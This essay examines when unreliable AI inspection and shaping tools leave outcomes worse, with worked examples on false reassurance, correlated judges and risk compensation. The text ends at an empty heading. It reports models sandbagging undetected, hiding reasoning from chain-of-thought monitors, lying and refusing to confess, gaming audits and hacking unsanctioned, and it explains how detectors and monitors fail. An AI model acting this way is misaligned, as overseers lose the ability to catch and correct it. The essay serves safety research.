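# When unreliable tools for inspecting and steering AI make outcomes worse, and what developers then owe

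## What are AI control tools, and why might developers have a duty to use them?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving people, and try to train away any they find. The methods for both are imperfect, and an imperfect method can leave people worse off than no method at all. Suppose a developer suspects that a new model misleads its users, and would not release it without a way to check. The developer runs a test for deception, finds none, and releases the model. If the test missed something, the public now faces a danger it would have avoided without the test.

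A control tool is any method for finding out or changing a model's dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Control tools include inspection tools, which provide information about a model without changing it, and shaping tools, which change its behaviour.

### Dispositions that nobody wrote

A programmer who wants a delivery app to accept tips writes code that makes it do so, but a language model's behavior comes from training. Its developer chooses a network design, a large body of text and a training procedure. The procedure has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text, and after each round it adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Later training uses example conversations or rewards the answers that graders prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*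 (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's strongest models, describes reward-based training that teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes its answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay he published in 2025 as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei likens this process to growing a plant, because the developer sets the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

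Training rewards a model for what it does, and models that work differently inside can behave the same way. A model that tells the truth and a model that tells graders what they believe is true will earn similar rewards wherever the graders can't see the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) makes this point about training on human preferences, which gives little insight into whether a model has adopted the desired values or learned to imitate them. The early training on text also has lasting effects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can play a conspiracy theorist as well as a climate scientist, and that later training as a helpful assistant does not remove this ability. Some of the results of training have surprised developers. *Singapore Consensus* (Song,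 Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, cites work in which widely used AI systems valued their own existence more than human well-being.

### What the tools do

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. To build one for lying, a researcher runs the model on many statements whose truth is known, records the activations h, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher can then use the same formula to score new answers. But the probe learns whatever correlated with truth in the examples. If the true examples were also the ones that followed instructions, the probe may detect obedience rather than truth.

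A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labelled examples. It rests on the hypothesis that models pack far more concepts into their activations than there are numbers to hold them, by letting the concepts overlap. The autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly every z equal to zero.

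Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the total size of the z's. Each direction is a candidate "feature", which a person or another AI model names by looking at the texts that activate it. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

In an *automated audit*, one AI model investigates another, the target. The investigator converses with the target, sets up scenarios, sometimes forces it to begin a reply with chosen words, and then reports the dispositions it suspects the target has. *Chain-of-thought reading* is a simpler method in which a monitor, usually a second language model, reads the reasoning that the first model writes out and flags problems such as a plan to cheat on the task.

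One of the two main shaping tools, *activation steering*, changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights. The developer records activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest replies, subtracts one set from the other, and adds the difference, called the steering vector, to the model's activations. Anthropic did something similar with a single feature and produced a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. The other tool, *corrective fine-tuning*, changes the weights. The developer collects cases in which the model behaved badly, supplies better responses, and trains the model further on them. Developers often search for inputs that make the model fail so they can train on those.

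### How reliable the inspection tools are

None of the inspection tools can currently show that a model lacks a bad disposition, though several detect one more often than expected by chance.

Even testing a lie detector is hard, because it takes a model that can be shown to believe the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), built 13 such models. One of them reasons in its chain of thought that the user is female, translates the user's sentences accordingly, and then denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The study scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt simply told a model to lie, two kinds of probe and a classifier based on word probabilities had median scores between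 0.81 and 0.85. On the models that had learned to lie in training, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A monitor reading the chain of thought scored 0.82 on these models, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed up there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They also replicated an earlier probe, which its developers had reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. After a correction to the code that set the probe's threshold, it caught 73.2%.

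Part of the reason is what probes learn. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models sums such as 7 + 6, told them to answer in square brackets, and compared how probes rated a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Nearly all existing probes tended to rank the wrong answer, which followed the formatting instruction, as more truthful. Every existing probe failed at least one of three tests with this design. The team's new probe passed all three, which is encouraging, but they had designed its training data with those confusions in mind and expect that others remain.

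The features that sparse autoencoders find may not be real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tested how many of them four leading designs would find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The designs found almost exclusively the common features, which is a problem for safety work because the disposition of interest may rarely appear. On real language models, autoencoders with key parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures.

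Audits have a mixed record. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access named the behaviour within ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, an auxiliary model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Steering the target towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. On the models hardest to audit, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

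Chain-of-thought reading is probably the most informative inspection tool now in use, and it is getting weaker. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list what it depends on: the model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, the reasoning must be readable, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch the harm in it, and reading it must add something to watching the model's actions. The text already matches the computation only loosely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a misleading hint swayed a model's answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and puts less incriminating material in it. When instructed to evade the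 monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI still released the model, citing other tests in which it kept within its permissions better than its predecessor. Six days later, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### The argument for a duty to use them

Some of these results are poor, but there is still a simple argument that developers ought to use the tools. A developer makes a system that acts, and the system's dispositions will affect people who had no part in making it. The developer chose to make it and expects to profit. With proprietary models, the developer is often the only party able to examine the weights and activations. If it can find out whether the system is inclined to do harm, and act on what it finds, without unreasonable expense or effort, it owes those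 people an attempt and is responsible for harm that an attempt would have prevented. People already hold drug manufacturers and dog breeders to something like this standard, and parents too, though much more leniently.

The case for a duty to correct AI models is stronger in one respect than the comparison with parents suggests. A parent who chooses not to shape a child's character may say that this leaves room for the child's own nature, but a developer that chooses not to correct a model leaves in place whatever traits it happened to instil in earlier training.

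A hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives the argument some support. Davies and Bearman call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

Pressure to develop and use such tools comes partly from inside the industry. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very capable systems work, and wants a tool that, like a medical scan, would reveal deceit, power-seeking and other faults. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As of December 2026, published test results on open models fall far short of that. Amodei did not want governments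 to mandate such scans, because it was unclear what a law should require; he preferred that companies disclose how they test. Song and colleagues, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several governments' safety institutes, make better auditing, monitoring and interpretability research priorities. They also note that existing rules and company commitments tie deployment decisions to risk assessments. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that without interpretability no one can fully establish a model's alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intend.

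A tool's unreliability does not seem to rule out a duty to use it. An audit that finds a third of planted behaviours is worth running, as long as nobody concludes that a model is safe because the audit found nothing. But developers owe it to people to use these tools only because doing so is likely to make those people safer. The duty is therefore a presumption, and it weakens wherever a tool can be expected to make matters worse.

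### How a tool can backfire

An inspection tool can mislead a developer about whether to deploy a model. In the opening case, a clean test result gave the developer more confidence than it justified. How often such false reassurance occurs depends partly on the test's error rate. Even a perfectly accurate tool can do harm if the protection it gives encourages the developer to release more powerful models or drop other safeguards. This effect is called risk compensation, and it also comes up in debates about seat belts.

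Shaping tools can also do harm. Training can hide an unwanted disposition instead of removing it, leaving residual misalignment, which means unwanted dispositions that persist after the model passes the usual tests. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought pressures the model to conceal bad intentions without changing its behaviour. Amodei argues that interpretability should work like a hidden exam, because a developer that trains a model on the exam's results destroys its value as an independent check. Shaping tools can also create new faults. Orgad and colleagues note that retraining a flawed model risks unexpected outcomes. Steering a model in one respect may make it less safe in others.

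In each of these cases, whether the tool has backfired depends on how the outcome compares with what would have happened without it, not on the tool's accuracy alone. Suppose the cautious developer of the opening case has a rival that would have released its own models untested, and both now use the same test, with the same rate of misses. The rival's test prevents the release of some dangerous models, though it also holds back a few good ones, and the dangerous models it misses would have been released anyway. The cautious developer would have kept its models in the laboratory without the test, but now releases the dangerous ones that the test misses.

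The comparison must be with what would actually have happened without the tool, which outsiders can rarely observe. Some evidence suggests that many developers resemble the rival. Orgad and colleagues report a widespread view that interpretability research has done little to inform deployment decisions. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after finding its reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so it evidently did not require a good result on that measure before release.

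## When does a test that makes mistakes leave its user worse off?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who can make a free observation before choosing what to do can expect to do at least as well as if they chose without it. This holds even for an unreliable test, because a person who knows how unreliable it is can give the result little weight or ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof is valid, so a free safety test can leave its user worse off on average only if one of the proof's assumptions fails, and several of them can fail for AI developers.

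### Good's theorem

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that has a 10% chance of being bad. Releasing a good model is worth +10, releasing a bad one is worth −150, and holding the model back is worth 0. Without a test, releasing the model is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 on average, so the developer holds it back.

Now give it a free test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are good and 810 of those pass, while 100 are bad and 10 of those pass. The average value of each choice then splits according to the test's result:

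| | Clean result | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +6.6 | −12.6 | −6 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the developer has to choose a whole row, and the better row totals 0. With the test, it can choose the better entry in each column, releasing after a clean result and holding back after a flag, for a total of +6.6. The best entry in a column is at least as high as any other entry there, so choosing column by column can never do worse than choosing a row. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, put the idea in a phrase: "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums". If f(j,k) is the table entry for act j and result k, then

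Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. The test is then useless, but it does no damage.

The theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation, calculated from the user's own beliefs. Ahmed and Salow's statement of it also assumes that the user updates those beliefs by the rules of probability, acts to maximise their own expected utility, and can make the observation without affecting anything the act's success depends on. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists other ways the guarantee can fail, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that other people's responses to new information can reduce welfare.

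### When the developer overrates the test

Suppose the developer believes that the test's sensitivity is 90%, but it is really 40%. The developer still releases after a clean result and expects +6.6. But 60 of the 100 bad models now pass instead of the expected 10, and the policy is worth 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. Of the 870 models that pass, 6.9% are bad, compared with the 1.2% the developer expects. The developer would have done better without the test, because it would have released no models and scored 0.

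Overestimating a test's sensitivity causes a loss only when it leads to a worse decision. If the true sensitivity is s, releasing after a clean result is worth 8.1 − 15(1 − s), which is zero when s is 46%. A developer that believes the sensitivity is 90% when it is 60% gains less than it expects, but is still better off than without the test. Below 46%, the false belief leads it to release when it should hold back. A developer that knew the true figure was 40% would hold back even after a clean result. The chance of a bad model would still be 6.9%, and release is worthwhile only when that chance is under 10/160, or 6.25%. The developer would score 0, as Good's theorem implies, so the whole loss of 0.9 comes from the false belief.

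Whether the user overestimates or underestimates the test also matters. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) compares people who overreact to information with people who underreact. In one example, an act gains 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only if success is at least 60% likely. A signal raises the chance from 50% to 56%, but the person reads it as 62.5%, acts, and loses about 2 on average. Someone who underreacts can miss opportunities, but never does worse with some information than with none. Likewise, if the developer thinks the test's sensitivity is 30% when it is 60%, it keeps holding back and forgoes a policy worth +2.1, but leaves nobody in more danger than before.

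It is easy to overrate a test. When Cooney and colleagues replicated a lie-detecting probe, it did much worse than its developers had reported. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats a signal's theoretical value as an upper bound on what its users get from it, since real people may misread it.

### When the developer would have released anyway

The result changes if the developer faces a deadline and would otherwise have released the model untested. The test still has a true sensitivity of 40%, and the developer still overrates it by as much. The outcome would have been −6 without the test and is −0.9 with it, so the test improves the outcome by 5.1, whereas in the cautious developer's case it made the outcome worse by 0.9.

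| True sensitivity | Outcome with the test | Change if the developer would have held back | Change if it would have released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.4 | −5.4 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −0.9 | −0.9 | +5.1 |
| 46% | 0 | 0 | +6.0 |
| 90% | +6.6 | +6.6 | +12.6 |

At 10% sensitivity the test flags good and bad models equally often, so its results carry no information. It still helps the developer in a hurry, because it stops a tenth of their releases, which lose 6 each on average. But it leaves the cautious developer much worse off, because they take a pass as permission to release.

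Whether the test helps or harms therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it. Outsiders can rarely observe that, but in this example a rough guess is enough. If q is the chance that the developer would have released without testing, the overrated test changes the outcome by 6q − 0.9 on average, which is an improvement when q is above 15%. The threshold would be different with other stakes, but even a modest chance that the developer would have skipped testing can make a poor test worth having.

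### When everyone knows how accurate the test is

Even a developer with correct beliefs about the test can make outcomes worse by using it, if someone else bears part of the harm. Good's theorem concerns only the aims of whoever decides. Suppose the developer knows that the sensitivity is 40% and receives all of the gain from a good release, but bears only 120 of the 150 lost in a bad one, while the public bears the other 30. Releasing without a test is worth −3 to the developer, so it would hold back. Releasing after a clean result is worth 8.1 − 0.06 × 120 = +0.9, so with the test it releases. The public loses 1.8 on average, and the total is again −0.9, though this time nobody has made a mistake.

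Saving effort can similarly benefit a tool's user at other people's expense. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) constructs a case in which a coarse AI signal lowers the quality of a person's decisions by about 17.6%, but the person is still better off overall because they spend less effort gathering information. If the decisions affect other people, those people are harmed by the lower quality without saving any effort.

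The same trouble arises when a fixed rule replaces judgement. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study what happens when a regulator, a prespecified statistical test or a legal obligation determines how someone acts on data. They prove that, for rules that depend only on the updated probabilities, more information never hurts if and only if the average loss under the rule is a concave function of the probability that the model is bad. Concave means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never passes above it.

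Suppose a company's policy is to release any model whose chance of being bad is below 8%, although release is worthwhile only below 6.25%. Without testing, a model with a 10% chance of being bad is not released, so there is no loss. The test with 40% sensitivity moves that probability either to 31%, where the company still holds the model back, or to 6.9%, where the company releases it at an average loss of about 1. The average loss over both results is 0.9, compared with zero without the test. A line between those two points passes above the curve at 10%, so the condition fails. The developer could know exactly how reliable the test is and still lose, because the policy fixes its release decision in advance.

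Other people, such as customers, also respond to test results. Suppose the test's true sensitivity is 60%, the developer knows it, and a bad model does damage of 150. Releasing after a clean result is then worth +2.1. If customers hear of the clean result and stop making their own checks, and the damage rises to 250, releasing is worth −1.9. A developer that foresaw this could keep the result private or hold the model back, but one that still assumed damage of 150 would release the model and lose.

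Finally, the test can change the thing it measures. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, gives an example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer tries ideas until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, because aligned and misaligned models are equally common among those that pass (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1).

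If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the post puts the probability that a passing model is aligned at about 10%, no better than before. This estimate assumes that small changes to a misaligned model are enough to get it past the test, so training will make those changes without removing the misalignment. A developer that still takes a pass to mean a 50% chance of alignment has then overrated its test, even if it measured the test's accuracy perfectly before training.

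### Tests that share a blind spot

Adding a second test to a weak one works well if the two make independent mistakes. Suppose each test has 40% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, and a developer releases only the models that neither test flags. Of 1,000 models, 729 good ones and 36 bad ones are released. This policy is worth +1.89, although either test alone would be too weak to act on.

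But suppose both tests miss the same 60 bad models and differ only in their false alarms. The policy is then worth 7.29 − 9 = −1.71, which is worse than with a single test, because the second test catches no more bad models and holds back more good ones. A developer that rates each test correctly but treats them as independent will release and expect +1.89. With only one test it would have held back, so adding the second leaves it worse off.

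Measured errors of AI judges, the language models that grade other models' answers in many audits, overlap a good deal. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges choosing the better of two answers. That makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the figure is the same when all ten agree. On a set of safety comparisons it was 2.9. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the correlation was 0.391, and nine judges amounted to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in number, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

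Using judges from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found substantial dependence between models' errors and that changing the provider or design did not guarantee independence. The paper also notes that disagreement between judges, a common warning sign, cannot reveal an error that all of them make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These experiments mostly concern ordinary judging tasks, and errors could overlap more or less when judges look for hidden dispositions.

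Human testers can also share blind spots, since they look for the faults they have thought of. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), standard alignment tests do not measure most of the behaviours identified in its reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident.

### Picking the best-scoring model

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the test, which weakens the evidence in two ways.

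The simpler danger is that a developer keeps trying until a model passes. Suppose the developer in the running example, whose test catches 40% of bad models, discards every flagged model and trains a replacement. If each new model has an independent 10% chance of being bad, 6.9% of released models will be bad, just as before. But models from the same project may be bad for the same reason. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post expected a lot of correlation, because alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, 10% of projects can produce only bad models and the rest only good ones. A bad model has a 60% chance of passing at each attempt, so a developer that keeps trying will almost always get one through. Every project then ends in a release, 10% of released models are bad, and the outcome is −6, the same as with no test.

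Choosing the option with the highest score adds another problem, because that score is usually inflated by luck. An entry on the *Effective Altruism Forum* titled *optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect. In it, three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by that much on average, even though each estimate was unbiased.

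Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. On a fresh set of questions, and under their assumption of normally distributed errors, the winner's gain is overstated by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the spread of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of the variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. More candidates and noisier tests both make it worse. In their main experiment the systems used the same questions at every round. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on questions the system had not used. With 256 questions, the excess fell to between 1 and 5 points. Most rewrites after the first were in fact harmful.

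The tasks included sorting questions by type and solving school mathematics problems. For tasks like these, the bias is easy to remedy by scoring the first and last versions on fresh questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh questions will not help if the test has a systematic blind spot, because the winning version will benefit from it on the new questions too.

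Developers may soon select models on safety scores very quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes runs in which twelve AI agents spent a week retraining a model to do better in an automated audit of ten kinds of misconduct. It warns that a model that can recognise the audit could behave well only when tested, so the score would measure its ability to detect tests rather than its safety. The audit also rates a model that has degenerated into babble as harmless, because its output contains nothing objectionable.

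*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) illustrates where repeated selection might lead. In its simulation, artificial "models" carried beliefs, and models with better test scores left more copies. Harmful beliefs that scored well started from a cluster making up 10% of the pool and ended as about 32% of the beliefs in the population. This result follows largely from the design, in which these beliefs scored as well as beneficial ones and better than neutral ones, so it doesn't show how common such dispositions are in real models.

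### Why the true sensitivity is so hard to find out

A developer can calculate a test's sensitivity to rare misbehaviour that a model does not hide. If a bad model produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts, a test of n independent prompts will miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to public sets of harmful requests. Such a model gets a clean result 73.1% of the time with 313 prompts, and 59.4% of the time with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set. AdvBench's sensitivity is therefore 40.6%, almost the same as that of the overrated test above. Reaching the break-even sensitivity of 46% takes 616 prompts, and bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000.

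A clean result does put an upper limit on the harm rate. The "rule of three" says that if there are no failures in n trials, the true rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, that is about one in 174. But the calculation assumes the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, and that the model behaves the same way on both.

A model that hides its dispositions breaks that assumption, so researchers can't calculate how often a test catches such models without trying it on some they know to be bad. They would not need many. If the test's true sensitivity were only 46%, it would have a 4.5% chance of catching four bad models out of four, so catching all four would be fair evidence that the test beats the break-even point, provided the four were representative.

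Finding even four confidently labelled examples is difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. The label requires a claim about the system's beliefs and goals, which its words alone may not be enough to establish.

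The usual substitutes all have faults. One popular benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze, which suggests it was writing fiction rather than trying to fool anyone. In another experiment, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it was very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been honest. Labels based on the chain of thought are clearer, but they count any deception the model doesn't write down as honesty, so a test validated on them may detect only deception that the model writes down.

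Researchers can also plant a bad disposition in a model on purpose and check whether a test finds it. Smith and colleagues doubt that this shows whether the test works, because a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may be acting on something like a reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A test that finds the reflex might miss a plan, or vice versa.

The planted disposition may not be there at all. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To qualify, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An auditor that reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right, and a study that counts a correct report as a miss will underestimate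 the audit's accuracy.

Small samples add to the doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had planted in a model, without knowing what they were looking for. That result alone is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Developers therefore have to rely on planted cases, honesty tests and probes, and then judge how far those results apply to the model they plan to release.

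## Can a safety gain be lost because people take more risk?

In most of the cases so far where a tool made outcomes worse, someone overestimated a test. Risk compensation can happen without this mistake. Even when a tool works, people may respond to the added safety by taking more risk, which can leave the danger as great as before, or greater.

Risk compensation is different from false reassurance. A smoker who gets a clean lung scan, concludes that cigarettes are doing no harm, and stops trying to quit is falsely reassured, because the scan is poor evidence about cancers that have yet to form. A racing driver who gets better brakes and takes the corners faster is compensating for a lower risk. The driver may be right about the brakes, and may have weighed the extra danger correctly against the chance of winning. Accurate information about a tool corrects false reassurance, but it does not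 reduce risk compensation and can even increase it, since a developer that learns its safeguards are better than it thought has a reason to take more risk.

### A developer with a tool that works

Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, works through the simplest version, with one developer and no rivals. The developer chooses how capable a model to release and how widely, which the model combines in a single number C. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The release either causes a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to the developer, or turns out safe, which is worth C + k. The constant k is what the developer has if it releases nothing, so it measures how much better the developer thinks life is without the new AI than after a catastrophe. The probability of survival is

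P = exp(−C/S).

It equals 1 when the developer releases nothing, falls as capability rises, and rises with safety work.

The developer wants to maximise exp(−C/S) × (C + k). A little more capability raises the second factor in the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the first in the proportion 1/S. The developer stops where these are equal, which gives

C = S − k and P = exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If S is less than k, it releases nothing. The table uses k = 1, and its last column adds an upper limit on capability.

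| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Survival | Developer's expected payoff | Survival if capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3.34 | 0.69 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer kept capability fixed. Instead, the developer triples capability, and the probability falls to 0.47. The developer has made no error, and by its own standards it is better off at every step.

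This happens because doubling safety work lets the developer have twice the capability at the same odds of survival, so it chooses more capability. How much more depends on k. If k is zero, the developer doubles its capability, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work is done. If k is positive, it more than doubles its capability, which lowers the odds of survival. The developer keeps some of the safety gain only if k is negative, meaning that it considers life without the new AI worse than the catastrophe. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical.

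The result does not require the exponential curve. Trammell also tries a survival probability of 1 − C²/S, which again stays constant when k = 0, this time at two-thirds. When k = 1, it falls from 0.89 to 0.80 to 0.75 as S rises from 1 to 5 to 16. Both curves, however, assume that safety work helps more with powerful systems than with modest ones. Trammell argues that this must hold over some range, because a developer that releases nothing is already certain to survive, leaving no danger for safety work to remove.

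Someone who has the same k as the developer, and gains as much from a safe release, should welcome the expected benefits even with the fall in survival. But suppose the public values life without the new AI at 5 instead of 1. Its expected payoff is then 5 at S = 1, where the developer releases nothing, but only 3.6 at S = 2 and 3.8 at S = 4. How much values differ in practice is disputed. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that people building powerful AI and people working on its safety could be told apart by their values, and thought they disagree mainly about how large the risks are. Trammell expected some difference in values, for instance between people who want great results within a few decades and people who care about the very long run, but agreed that differences in belief might matter more.

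### How much restraint there is to lose

The basic model lets capability grow without limit, which Trammell calls a strong assumption. If capability beyond C = 3 is of no use, the developer reaches that limit at S = 4 and gains nothing by taking more risk. Further safety work then makes the release safer. As the last column of the table shows, the chance of survival falls to 0.47, then climbs back to 0.61 at S = 6 and reaches 0.83 at S = 16.

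Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements persuaded people to fly. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from taking more risk beyond slightly cheaper tickets and a few saved minutes, so later improvements made each flight much safer. Heroin, another of his examples, is still at the early stage, where making it safer could increase deaths. It kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger keeps most people away, and a version exactly as safe as alcohol might become popular enough to kill more.

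Compensation can therefore be large only if safety concerns are making a developer take much less risk than it otherwise would. A commenter on the post objected that AI developers show no such restraint and perhaps never will, in which case safety work would not lead them to take more risk and is simply good. The same commenter added that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will proceed while the others wait.

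Trammell largely accepted the point about the present. He guessed that safety concerns hardly constrained developers at the time, but would if they became able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. He also distinguished work that makes a system safer from work that shows how dangerous it is. A shaping tool that removes a bad disposition raises S. An audit that finds a model more dangerous than its developer believed leaves S unchanged but gives the developer a reason for caution. An inspection tool can have either effect, depending on whether it mainly stops bad models or corrects an optimistic estimate.

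By late 2026 AI companies were talking about restraint more than they were practising it. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that Amodei called in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan writes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop. If companies do slow down, risk compensation becomes a more serious possibility, because a new safety technique would then give them a reason to speed up again.

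### When the developer also overrates the tool

Risk compensation and false reassurance can occur together. If the developer believes there is twice as much effective safety work as there really is, then at S = 2 it acts as though S were 4 and chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1. This lowers the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.22. The developer expects a payoff of 1.89 but gets 0.89 on average, less than the 1 it would get by releasing nothing. When the developer's beliefs are accurate, compensation never leaves it worse off on average than releasing nothing.

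The effect of the next piece of safety work depends most on whether the developer misjudges the improvement, not just the starting level. Suppose S quadruples from 4 to 16, but the developer thinks it has doubled from 2 to 4. The developer raises capability from 1 to 3, and survival improves from 0.78 to 0.83. A developer that judged S correctly throughout would have raised capability from 3 to 15, and survival would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.39. Trammell draws the odd conclusion that, other things equal, people who want to reduce risk should prefer safety work that others underrate. He adds that nobody can take this very far, since a developer has to know about a technique to use it.

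### What rivals add

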